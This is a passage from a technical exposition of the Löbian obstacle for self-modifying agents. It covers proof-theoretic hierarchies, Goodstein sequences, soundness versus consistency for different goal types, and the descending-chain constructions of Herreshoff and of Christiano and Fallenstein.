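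T then proves, without using any facts about how A0 chooses, that any action A0 might take achieves the goal. A1 can complete its argument only if A0's choice makes no difference or T is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would have to prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst available policy, so nobody would choose it as a safe default.

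Adding step 2 to the axioms would make the theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory that extends ZFC and includes the soundness schema for itself, that is, the axiom "if this theory proves φ(x), then φ(x)" for every formula φ. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, when φ is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to the statement that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

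A1 is allowed to act only on what T proves, and T does not prove its own soundness. T may well be sound, so this obstacle is not evidence that A0 would do harm.

A1 also cannot avoid the problem by leaving its own code alone. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action includes the internal state in which it leaves the agent, so keeping the old program is itself a choice of successor. The same difficulty arises for Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that any particular rewrite would do strictly better than carrying on as before. For all it can prove, its current theory might be inconsistent. It could then verify a proof in favour of any policy, and by luck that policy might be the best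 one.

### Stronger theories for earlier agents

The simplest repair gives the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, which consists of the axiom

for every x, □_T φ(x) → φ(x)

for each formula φ. Let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+1 can build one that uses T, because step 2 is the axiom in which φ(x) is the formula "if A0 takes action x, then G". An agent that uses T+2 can build one that uses T+1 for the same reason.

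Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with ZFC as T. All the theories in the sequence are consistent if ZFC is consistent with an added axiom for an inaccessible cardinal, a set so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. An agent that starts with the seventh theory can justify a successor that uses the sixth, and so on down to ZFC. This argument cannot justify another rewrite after those seven.

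By Löb's theorem, an agent that uses T+5 cannot prove that T+5 is sound. It cannot prove that a stronger theory such as T+6 is sound either, because T+6 proves everything that T+5 does. So however an agent chooses its successor, the number after the plus sign has to fall by at least one each time.

Starting with an infinite number does not help either. Let T+ω be the theory that combines the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. It proves the soundness of each of these theories, but not its own. An agent that uses T+ω can give its successor a theory with an enormous number, such as T+1,000,000, but that number is finite and must decrease with each later successor. The theories continue past T+ω to T+(ω+1), T+(ω+2) and beyond. The numbers in these names are *ordinals*, which extend the counting order beyond the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω.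 Every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a line of successors must end if each one's theory has a smaller ordinal than the last.

### What the descent loses

If T is sound, so is every theory in the sequence, and no agent acts on a false theorem. But each agent can prove less than its parent. For instance, T+1 proves Con(T), but T does not. The lost theorems also include some that are not about proofs or axioms, the best known of which are about Goodstein sequences.

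Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, defines Goodstein sequences using numbers written as sums of powers of a base, with the exponents, and any exponents within them, written in the same base. For example, 34 in base 3 is 3³ + 2·3 + 1. Each step replaces the base everywhere with the next larger whole number and then subtracts 1. Replacing 3 with 4 in the example gives 4⁴ + 2·4 + 1 = 265, and subtracting 1 gives 264. The next step starts from the new number and the new base. If the sequence reaches 0, it stays there.

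Starting from 3 in base 2, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence does reach 0, after 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps. (This number of steps has more than 121 million digits.)

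Goodstein used the ordinals in the last column to prove that every such sequence reaches 0. Increasing the base does not change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base both times, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore keep decreasing as long as the numbers are above 0, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot continue forever.

All these ordinals lie below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and the proof relies on the fact that no infinite sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is strictly decreasing. Gentzen used this principle to prove the consistency of PA, so PA cannot prove it. Rathjen found in Goodstein's correspondence that an early draft of the 1944 paper claimed that PA does not prove the theorem about sequences either. Paul Bernays, who refereed the paper, objected that the general form of the theorem, which lets the base increase by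 any amount, cannot even be stated in PA, and Goodstein removed the claim. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove the version given here, in which the base always increases by 1.

For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, because this is a true Σ1 sentence and PA proves all of those. PA+1 proves the general theorem. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) recalls the two results behind this. Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀, and Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed that PA together with its soundness schema proves induction up to ε₀. The step from the first result to the second is like step 2 of A1's argument. PA proves that Gentzen's method yields a PA proof for each starting number m, so PA proves "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0". The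 soundness schema for PA then gives "for every m, the sequence from m reaches 0".

Suppose an action starts a machine that takes a number from a user, runs the Goodstein sequence from that number and then switches off. The goal requires that the machine eventually switch off whatever number the user enters. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that this action is acceptable. A successor that uses PA cannot prove this, so it will not take the action, even though the action is acceptable.

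### Consistency and Π1-soundness

Step 2 needs only the instances of the soundness schema for formulas of the form b → G, where G is one fixed goal. How much A1 must prove about S depends on the logical form of G. If b → G is a Π1 sentence ("every number passes this mechanical check"), proving Con(S) is enough.

A theory S is *Π1-sound* if all its Π1 theorems are true. PA can express this with the soundness schema for S restricted to Π1 formulas. For any theory S that contains PA, PA proves that the Π1-soundness of S is equivalent to its consistency. Soundness immediately implies consistency, because 0 = 1 is trivially a Π1 sentence and the schema's axiom for it amounts to Con(S).

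The proof of the other direction formalizes in PA the earlier argument that a consistent theory has no false Π1 theorems. Suppose Con(S) holds and, for some x, S proves a Π1 formula φ(x) that is false. Then the negation of φ(x) is a true Σ1 sentence. PA proves that every true Σ1 sentence is provable in PA, and therefore in S, which contains PA. So S proves both φ(x) and its negation, which contradicts Con(S).

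In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein gives this argument for using consistency in agents of this type. The argument needs very little of PA's strength. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) reports that S¹₂, a far weaker theory, proves the equivalence for a slightly narrower class of formulas whose checks run quickly.

The equivalence replaces an infinite list of axioms, one for each Π1 formula, with the single sentence Con(S), but the Löbian obstacle remains. If A0 uses A1's own theory T, A1 must prove Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out just as Löb's theorem rules out the full schema.

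A1 needs at least Con(S), at any rate in Fallenstein and Soares's model. Suppose T proves that a particular action is worse than the successor's fallback. If T also proves step 2, then it proves that S does not prove this action to be at least as good as the fallback. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T has proved that S is consistent.

### Safety goals and the button

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is that the world is never destroyed, or more formally, "for every t, the world is not destroyed before time t". If the world is computable, only a limited amount of computation can happen before time t, so each t can be checked mechanically and the goal is a Π1 sentence. A finite computation also determines whether A0 takes a given action. So b → G is Π1 too, since it means that for every t, either A0 does not take action b or the world is not destroyed before t.

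Con(S) is no longer enough when the goal is that a certain button eventually gets pressed, which is the Σ1 sentence "for some t, the button is pressed before time t". Let A0 use the theory W from the previous section, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose A0 can switch on a machine that checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and presses the button if it finds one that codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. W proves that such a number exists, so it also proves that the machine will eventually press the button if A0 switches it on. A0's rule therefore allows it to switch on the machine and then do nothing more. If PA is consistent, the search goes on forever and the machine never presses the button.

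Let A1 use PA + Con(PA). PA proves that W is consistent if PA is, so A1 can prove Con(W). A1 can also prove that the machine will never press the button, and therefore that its successor's plan will fail even though the successor's theory is consistent. For the safety goal, however, an A0 with this theory is reliable. Because W is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true despite its false axiom, including any theorem that an action will never lead to the destruction of the world.

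For the button, A1 needs the stronger statement that every Σ1 theorem of S is true. Logicians call this *Σ1-soundness* or 1-consistency. It is a kind of consistency, since it holds exactly when S remains consistent after all true Π1 sentences are added as axioms. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes such links between soundness for a class of formulas and consistency under a stronger notion of proof.

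How much stronger Σ1-soundness is can be seen from Goodstein sequences. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), PA proves that its own Σ1-soundness is equivalent to a version of Goodstein's theorem. In this version, the base may increase by any amounts that follow a primitive recursive rule, which is a simple kind of computable rule, instead of always increasing by 1. So if A1's theory contains PA, and A1 wants to trust a PA-based successor with every goal of the button type, its theory has to prove this version of Goodstein's theorem. It gets no such theorem from Con(PA). (An endless line of successors raises a further problem for the button goal, Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", from *The Procrastination Paradox*.)

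Once A1 has proved Σ1-soundness, it can also handle more complicated goals, such as "every request eventually receives an answer". This is a Π2 sentence, which has the form "for every r, some number passes this check". If S proves it, then S also proves, for each particular request r, the Σ1 sentence that r will receive an answer. Each of these sentences is true by Σ1-soundness, so every request receives an answer. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) gives the general rule that soundness for a class of formulas is equivalent to soundness for the wider class that allows one more "for every" at the front.

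### Deadlines and discounting

Consistency is enough for some goals besides those of the form "never do this." The button goal becomes one of them if it has a deadline. "The button is pressed before time 1000" can be checked in finitely many steps, so it counts as Π1. If A0's theory is consistent and proves that an action will get the button pressed by then, the action will do so. The deadline has to be a definite number, because "the button is pressed before some deadline" is the Σ1 goal again.

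Fallenstein and Soares extend this to an agent that compares expected utilities over an unlimited future. At each time step t, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. A0 has to prove that the total for some action is at least the total for the fallback. Both totals are infinite sums, so it is not obvious that this inequality has the form "every number passes a certain mechanical check".

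After n steps, however, the action can add at most the sum of the remaining weights to its total. So the action does at least as well as the fallback exactly if, for all n and m,

(the action's weighted utility up to step n) + (all the weights after step n) ≥ (the fallback's weighted utility up to step m).

If the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights are computable fractions, a program can check each instance of the condition by comparing two fractions. The condition is therefore a Π1 sentence, and a proof that A0's theory is consistent is enough for A1 to rely on A0's comparisons.

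The wording "at least as good" is essential because "strictly better" is a Σ1 sentence. Showing that one total is strictly greater than another requires finding a step at which the first is ahead by more than the second could still gain. Requiring a fixed margin makes the sentence Π1 again, because "better by at least 1/1000" is an "at least" comparison with 1/1000 added to the second total.

The table lists what A1 must prove about A0's theory S to carry out step 2 for each type of goal. The last row applies when A1 wants to use the same argument for every goal its language can express.

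| Goal | Form of the sentence A0 proves | What A1 must prove about S |
|---|---|---|
| The button is pressed before time 1000 | finite check | Con(S) |
| For every t, the world is not destroyed before time t | Π1 | Con(S) |
| Discounted utility is at least that of the fallback | Π1 | Con(S) |
| Discounted utility is strictly greater than that of the fallback | Σ1 | Σ1-soundness |
| The button is eventually pressed | Σ1 | Σ1-soundness |
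| Every request eventually receives an answer | Π2 | Σ1-soundness |
| Any goal that arithmetic can express | any | the full soundness schema |

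## Endless chains in which each theory proves the next one sound

An agent that starts with T+7 can have at most seven generations of successors, and starting from a larger ordinal only delays the end. A line of successors that can always continue needs a sequence of theories with no last one.

Arranging the theories in a circle does not work, because a theory could then prove its own consistency, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. Suppose T₀ proves Con(T₁), T₁ proves Con(T₂), and T₂ proves Con(T₀). Since the proof in T₁ can be verified in T₀, T₀ proves that Con(T₂) is a theorem of T₁. T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory's Π1 theorems, such as Con(T₂), are true, so T₀ proves Con(T₂). Repeating this step with T₂ shows that T₀ proves Con(T₀), so T₀ is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

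An endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … never returns to its starting point, so this argument does not touch it. The simplest such sequence is the *naive chain*. Each theory Tₙ in it consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

In other words, Tₙ contains the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses T₀ could build one that uses T₁, which could build one that uses T₂, and so on. Each time, step 2 of the parent's argument would be an axiom of the parent's theory. (The numbers here go up from parent to successor, whereas in the sequence T+1, T+2, … the parent has the larger number.)

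### A definition with no starting point

The definition looks circular. One can write down T+1 once T is known, and then T+2, but T₀ refers to T₁, which refers to T₂, and no theory in the sequence is known at the outset. The definition might therefore fit no sequence, or more than one. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, a brief technical note by Stiennon, shows that it fits exactly one. Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, had proved this result at a MIRI workshop in December 2013.

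The diagonal lemma gives us such a sequence. We define all the theories at once with a single formula A(n, a), meaning "a is an axiom of theory n". The lemma lets A refer to its own Gödel number, so the axioms of theory n can mention proofs from the axioms A assigns to theory n+1. We can check whether a string is an axiom of T₀ in finitely many steps, without knowing what T₁ proves. The string must either be an axiom of PA or have the form displayed above, with 1 as the number of the other theory.

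To show uniqueness, suppose PA proves that two sequences, U₀, U₁, … and V₀, V₁, …, both fit the definition. Let E be the sentence "for every n, Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems". Now reason in PA and assume that PA proves E. Every Uₙ contains PA, so it proves E, and in particular it proves that Uₙ₊₁ and Vₙ₊₁ have the same theorems. Uₙ has the axiom "if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)", so it also proves "if Vₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)", which is the corresponding axiom of Vₙ. So Uₙ proves everything that Vₙ does, and the converse follows by exchanging U and V. PA therefore proves "if PA proves E, then E", and by Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

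If each theory referred only to earlier ones, ordinary induction would be enough to prove uniqueness. Stiennon finds it interesting that uniqueness also holds when the references never reach a beginning.

Uniqueness also implies that every theory in the naive chain is inconsistent. Let every Uₙ be the theory whose only axiom is a contradiction. Since Uₙ₊₁ proves every formula, the axiom "if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)" amounts to φ(x). PA together with all such axioms is therefore inconsistent and has the same theorems as Uₙ. So the sequence of theories Uₙ fits the definition of the naive chain, and only one sequence fits it.

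### Renumbering a proof

That argument is quick, but a more concrete one better shows what went wrong. If we had a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀, we could add 1 to the number of every theory it mentions. The axioms of PA would still be axioms of PA. An axiom of the form "if T₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)" would become "if T₂ proves φ′(x), then φ′(x)", where φ′ is φ with its theory numbers raised by 1, and this is an axiom of T₁. The result would be a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁.

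The procedure is mechanical, so PA can prove that it always works. PA therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, so is T₁, or equivalently Con(T₁) → Con(T₀). T₀ also proves Con(T₁), because its soundness axiom for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T₁). So T₀ proves Con(T₀), and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to T₁ and every later theory.

A formula in the proof may contain numerals that have nothing to do with theories, and nothing marks which numerals these are. The uniqueness result avoids this problem. If we drop T₀ from the chain and rename T₁ as T₀, T₂ as T₁, and so on, the shifted sequence fits the same definition as the original. PA therefore proves that the original T₀ and T₁ have the same theorems, which is all the renumbering was meant to show.

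### The collapse lemma

Renumbering requires all the theories to have the same form. But the chain still fails if each Tₙ has some axioms of its own, or if each theory proves only that the next is consistent (which is enough for Π1 goals), as long as the base theory can prove that the whole chain works. This follows from a lemma that Łełyk and Walsh credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay.

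Let B be a base theory such as PA, and let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be theories that an algorithm can list, all of which contain B, as B can prove. Suppose that each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), and that B proves this as a single general statement:

for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

Then all the Tₙ are inconsistent. The proof applies Löb's theorem to the sentence χ, "for every n, Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Reason in B, and assume that B proves χ.
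2. Every Tₙ contains B, so Tₙ proves χ. In particular, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By the general statement, Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). So Tₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, which is what χ says.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof in B of □_B χ → χ. By Löb's theorem, B proves χ.
5. T₀ contains B, so T₀ proves that T₁ is inconsistent. But T₀ also proves Con(T₁), so T₀ is inconsistent, and the same goes for every later theory.

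*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves the lemma for a much weaker base theory, elementary arithmetic (EA), which has exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. The proof applies Gödel's second theorem directly to EA + D, where D is the statement that a sequence of this kind exists and its first theory is consistent. Working in EA + D, we take such a sequence and remove its first theory, T₀. The rest is again a sequence of this kind, and T₀ can prove that it is. T₀ also proves that the new first theory, T₁, is consistent, so T₀ proves D. Since T₀ is consistent and contains EA, EA + D is consistent. We showed this within EA + D, so that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so no such sequence exists.

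The philosopher Stephen Yablo devised a paradox in ordinary language with the same endless structure. It consists of an infinite list of sentences, each of which reads "All the sentences after this one are untrue". If one sentence is true, all the later ones are untrue, including the next one. But the next one must also be true, because every sentence after it is untrue. This is a contradiction, so no sentence on the list can be true. But if none is true, then every sentence is followed only by untrue ones, which makes them all true. The list is therefore contradictory, although no sentence on it refers to itself, directly or indirectly.

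The lemma covers the naive chain because PA proves directly from the definition that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). But the lemma applies only if B has a single proof that covers all n. If each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) but B cannot prove that they all do, step 3 cannot be carried out in B, and the lemma does not rule out the chain. Pakhomov and Walsh note that such chains exist, and that discovering them answered a question of the logician Haim Gaifman.

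### A condition in each axiom

Herreshoff's repair of the naive chain, which appears in his paper with Yudkowsky, uses this opening. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The theory Tₙ now consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The new axiom is the old one with the condition ψ(n) in front. Assuming that ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n by a mechanical check. T₀ therefore proves ψ(0), which removes the condition from its axioms and gives it the full soundness schema for T₁. In the same way, each Tₙ has the schema for Tₙ₊₁, so an agent that uses any of these theories can build a successor that uses the next.

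But "for every n, ψ(n)" is just Con(ZF), which PA does not prove. The table shows how this affects what PA can prove about the chain, again assuming that ZF is consistent.

| Statement | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| ψ(n), for a particular number n | yes, by checking n |
| For every n, ψ(n) | no, since this is Con(ZF) |
| Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), for a particular number n | yes |
| For every n, if ψ(n), then Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) | yes |
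| For every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) | no |

The last row is the hypothesis of the collapse lemma. The obvious proof would combine the fourth row with the second, but PA does not prove the second. PA cannot prove the last row in any other way either. If it did, the lemma would make T₀ inconsistent, and a separate argument shows that T₀ is consistent. This reasoning adapts Fallenstein's argument for a closely related chain. A base theory that proves Con(ZF) does prove the last row, so in such a theory the chain collapses.

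Łełyk and Walsh present a chain of the same type, with a weak fragment of PA as the base theory, and credit the technique to the logician Albert Visser. Their condition is that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, so a single contradiction would switch off every later axiom as well. In Herreshoff's version, it would switch off only the axioms of the theory whose number codes the contradiction. If ZF is consistent, no axiom in either chain is ever switched off.

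A condition about ZF looks out of place in the axioms of an agent that may never have to reason about sets. Łełyk and Walsh observe that the known descending chains generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to define one using only natural theories. The repair works only if PA can verify every instance of ψ but not the general statement. ZF also has to be strong enough for the consistency proof below.

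### What the successors keep

In the finite sequences, the last agent had only the original theory T, so when T was PA, it could not prove Goodstein's theorem. The successors in Herreshoff's chain do not lose this theorem. Each Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, which contains PA, so every theory in the chain contains PA+1. Each Tₙ therefore proves the soundness of a theory that contains PA+1, so it also contains PA+2 and, by the same argument, PA+3, PA+4 and so on. Since PA+1 proves that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, every agent in the chain would approve the machine that runs a Goodstein sequence and then switches off.

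Each theory is still weaker than the one before. If Tₙ₊₁ proves a sentence, PA can verify the proof, and Tₙ can then use its soundness axiom to prove the sentence too. So Tₙ contains Tₙ₊₁. It also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove if it is consistent.

T₀ therefore contains all the other theories. An agent may still have reason to use T₁, which proves less, because an agent that uses T₀ can certify a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀. Besides, if the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use a theory, nobody could use any sound theory, since adding Con(T) to a sound theory T always gives a stronger one.

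### The first false line

The proof that Herreshoff's theories are consistent takes place mostly inside ZF. It needs a formula for truth in arithmetic, which PA does not have. ZF can define one because the natural numbers form a set there.

Reason in ZF, and suppose that some theory Tₙ has a false theorem. Take a proof of it and look for the first false line. (A line with free variables counts as true if it holds for all their values.) All the earlier lines are true, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so the first false line cannot come from earlier lines by a rule. It must be an axiom. It is not an axiom of PA, because those are all true. So it is one of the added axioms:

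if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

A conditional is false only if its condition is true and its conclusion false. So if Tₙ has a false theorem, then ψ(n) is true and Tₙ₊₁ also has a false theorem, namely φ(x) for some x.

Now suppose, still in ZF, that T₀ is inconsistent. Then it has the false theorem 0 = 1. So ψ(0) holds and T₁ has a false theorem, so ψ(1) holds and T₂ has a false theorem, and by induction ψ(n) holds for every n. This means that ZF is consistent. ZF therefore proves

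if T₀ is inconsistent, then Con(ZF).

The remaining step takes place outside ZF. If T₀ were inconsistent, some ordinary number would code a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀. ZF would then prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and hence prove Con(ZF). By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is consistent, and so are all the later theories, since T₀ contains them.

Łełyk and Walsh reach the same result from the other end of the chain. Translated to Herreshoff's version, they assume in ZF that ZF is inconsistent and take the smallest n for which ψ(n) fails. PA can refute ψ(n) by checking the contradiction. The axioms that Tₙ adds to PA are conditional on ψ(n), so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. Tₙ₋₁ adds the soundness schema for PA, so it is PA+1. Tₙ₋₂ is PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which is PA+n. ZF proves that each of these theories is sound, so T₀ is consistent. So ZF again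 proves that T₀ can be inconsistent only if ZF is consistent.

ZF also proves Con(T₀) without any assumption. Suppose in ZF that T₀ is inconsistent. By the argument just given, ZF is consistent. ZF also proves every true Σ1 sentence, so it proves that T₀ is inconsistent and hence that ZF is consistent. By the formalised second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent. This is a contradiction, so ZF proves Con(T₀). The result does not conflict with the second theorem, because T₀ is weaker than ZF.

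### The false theorem

Consistency is weaker than soundness, and Herreshoff's theories are unsound. Every theory in the chain proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, that is, that ZF is inconsistent.

The derivation resembles the proof of the collapse lemma. Let F be the sentence "for some n, ψ(n) is false", and let χ now be the sentence "every Tₙ proves F". Working in PA, suppose that PA proves χ. Then every Tₙ proves χ, and hence proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves F. Tₙ can then argue by cases. If some ψ(m) is false, F holds. If none is false, ψ(n) is true, so the soundness axiom for F applies, and F holds because Tₙ₊₁ proves it. So every Tₙ proves F, which is χ. This argument shows that PA proves □_PA χ → χ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves χ. Since PA's theorems are true, every theory in the chain does prove F.

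The same kind of reasoning led to a contradiction in the naive chain. With the condition ψ(n), it instead leads to a proof in Tₙ that the condition fails for some number. T₀ proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but it also proves that not all instances hold. This makes it what Gödel called ω-inconsistent, like the theory W, which has the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Unlike in W, the false statement is not itself an axiom of Herreshoff's theories but follows from their soundness schemas.

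T₀ also proves that the useful part of the chain is finite. According to F, there is a first n for which ψ(n) fails, and for that n, Tₙ is no stronger than PA and has no soundness schema for the next theory. An agent that uses T₀ would therefore conclude that its successors end after n generations, and that each trusts the next only up to that point. If ZF is consistent, this n is a nonstandard element e in a model of T₀, and the model represents the chain as a finite sequence from PA+e down through PA+(e−1) and PA+(e−2) to PA. Counting down from e never reaches a standard number in finitely many steps, so no real successor reaches the supposed end. The chain avoids the limit on decreasing ordinals because the number that decreases is nonstandard.

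An agent with this belief is still right about every particular number it will ever check, so it never reaches a generation at which it must refuse to build a successor. If its world has resources for only finitely many generations, it is also right that the line of agents will end, even if its stated reason is wrong. And because every Tₙ is consistent, the agent's proofs are reliable for Π1 goals, such as never destroying the world.

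The defence fails when the goal is for a button to eventually get pressed. An agent that uses T₀ can go wrong in the same way as one that uses W, except that the useless machine it switches on would search for a contradiction in ZF instead of PA. Every successor could make the same mistake, because every Tₙ proves F.

The error also affects the trust between agents that the chain was meant to establish. T₀ proves the soundness schema for T₁, including the instance "if T₁ proves F, then F". This instance is false, because T₁ proves F and F is false. The parent therefore has a valid proof from its own axioms that its successor's theorems are true, even though both prove the false statement F.

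Fallenstein treats this unsoundness as a defect and replaces the soundness schema in each axiom with the single sentence Con(Tₙ₊₁), which gives a chain of sound theories. Changing ψ alone would not have been enough, because a more general theorem shows that the theories in an endless chain of this kind cannot all be sound if each one proves the full soundness schema for the next.

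## An endless chain in which each theory proves the next one consistent

Fallenstein keeps Herreshoff's condition ψ(n) but makes each theory claim less about the next. The construction is joint work with Paul Christiano from the MIRI workshop of December 2013. Each theory Tₙ now consists of PA and a single further axiom:

if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

In symbols, this is ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁), where ψ(n) means "n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Herreshoff's condition used ZF, but the change makes no practical difference, because PA proves that ZFC is consistent if and only if ZF is. Each theory's definition again refers to the next theory, which is not yet defined, and the diagonal lemma again supplies a sequence that satisfies the definition.

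Logicians already knew such chains were possible. Łełyk and Walsh credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the theorem that there is a computable sequence of sound theories, all containing PA, in which each proves the next one consistent. Christiano and Fallenstein's version stays close to Herreshoff's, so the change that makes the theories sound is easy to see.

### The first two theories, step by step

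For n = 0, the axiom that T₀ adds to PA is

if 0 is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T₁ is consistent.

T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent in three steps.

1. Decode the number 0. In the toy code it is a blank line, which contains no formula, so it is not a proof of anything in ZFC or in any other theory.
2. This check is a finite computation, so PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves ψ(0), and so does T₀, which contains PA.
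3. T₀ has the axiom ψ(0) → Con(T₁) and proves ψ(0). It follows that T₀ proves Con(T₁).

T₁ has the axiom "if 1 is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T₂ is consistent". In the toy code 1 is a single symbol, which is not a proof either. So PA proves ψ(1), and T₁ proves Con(T₂). The same steps work for every later theory as long as ZFC is consistent. An agent that uses Tₙ has to check only the number n, which for the theory numbered 1,000,000 is a single seven-digit number.

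The axiom's condition, that a blank line is not a proof in ZFC, is unrelated to its conclusion, that T₁ is consistent. Formal logic doesn't require the two halves of a conditional to be connected. Since PA proves ψ(0), T₀ has exactly the same theorems as PA + Con(T₁).

The condition doesn't change what any particular Tₙ proves. As in Herreshoff's chain, it is there to stop PA from proving the single general statement that every theory proves the next one consistent. If PA proved that statement, the collapse lemma would apply.

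### A similar but much stronger sentence

It is easy to misread the axiom of T₀ as

ZFC is consistent if 0 is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

This is the sentence ψ(0) → Con(ZFC). Its conclusion is about ZFC, whereas the real axiom's is about T₁. On this reading the construction looks absurd, as if inspecting a blank line could prove set theory consistent.

The misread sentence is in fact true if ZFC is consistent, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. But PA does not prove it. PA proves ψ(0), so it also proves that ψ(0) → Con(ZFC) is equivalent to Con(ZFC). Anyone who adds the misread sentence to PA has simply added the consistency of ZFC, and the harmless-looking condition contributes nothing. (The same goes for ZF.)

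The table compares the sentences, assuming that ZFC is consistent. All four are then true.

| Sentence | Does PA prove it? | Does T₀ prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| ψ(0) | yes, by checking the number 0 | yes |
| ψ(0) → Con(T₁) | no | yes, it is an axiom |
| ψ(0) → Con(ZFC) | no, it is equivalent to Con(ZFC) | no |
| For every n, ψ(n) | no, this is Con(ZFC) | no |

PA does not prove the second sentence because that sentence and ψ(0) together give Con(T₁). T₁ contains PA, so PA would then prove its own consistency. T₀ does not prove the last two because it is weaker than ZFC. ZFC proves Con(T₁), as the next proof implies, and therefore proves everything that T₀ does. If T₀ proved Con(ZFC), ZFC would prove it too.

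An agent in this chain therefore never assumes that ZFC is consistent, and adding that assumption to the theories would make the chain collapse.

### Why the theories are consistent

The obvious way to show that T₀ is consistent would be to show that its axioms are true. Its one new axiom is true if T₁ is consistent. To show that T₁ is consistent, we would turn to its new axiom, which is true if T₂ is consistent, and so on, without ever reaching a theory whose consistency we can establish independently.

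Fallenstein's proof considers what the chain would look like if ZFC were *in*consistent, because it would then have an end. Let P₀ be PA, let P₁ be PA + Con(PA), and in general let Pₖ₊₁ be Pₖ + Con(Pₖ). Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3 were the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. The first four theories would then be these:

| Theory | Its added axiom | What the axiom amounts to | Same theorems as |
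|---|---|---|---|
| T₃ | ψ(3) → Con(T₄) | nothing, since PA refutes ψ(3) | P₀, which is PA |
| T₂ | ψ(2) → Con(T₃) | Con(P₀) | P₁ |
| T₁ | ψ(1) → Con(T₂) | Con(P₁) | P₂ |
| T₀ | ψ(0) → Con(T₁) | Con(P₂) | P₃ |

The general proof has the same structure as this example and as the second consistency proof for Herreshoff's chain.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) fails. PA refutes ψ(n), so Tₙ proves nothing beyond PA.
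2. For every number below n, PA proves that the condition holds. So Tₙ₋₁ has the same theorems as P₁, Tₙ₋₂ has the same theorems as P₂, and T₀ has the same theorems as Pₙ.
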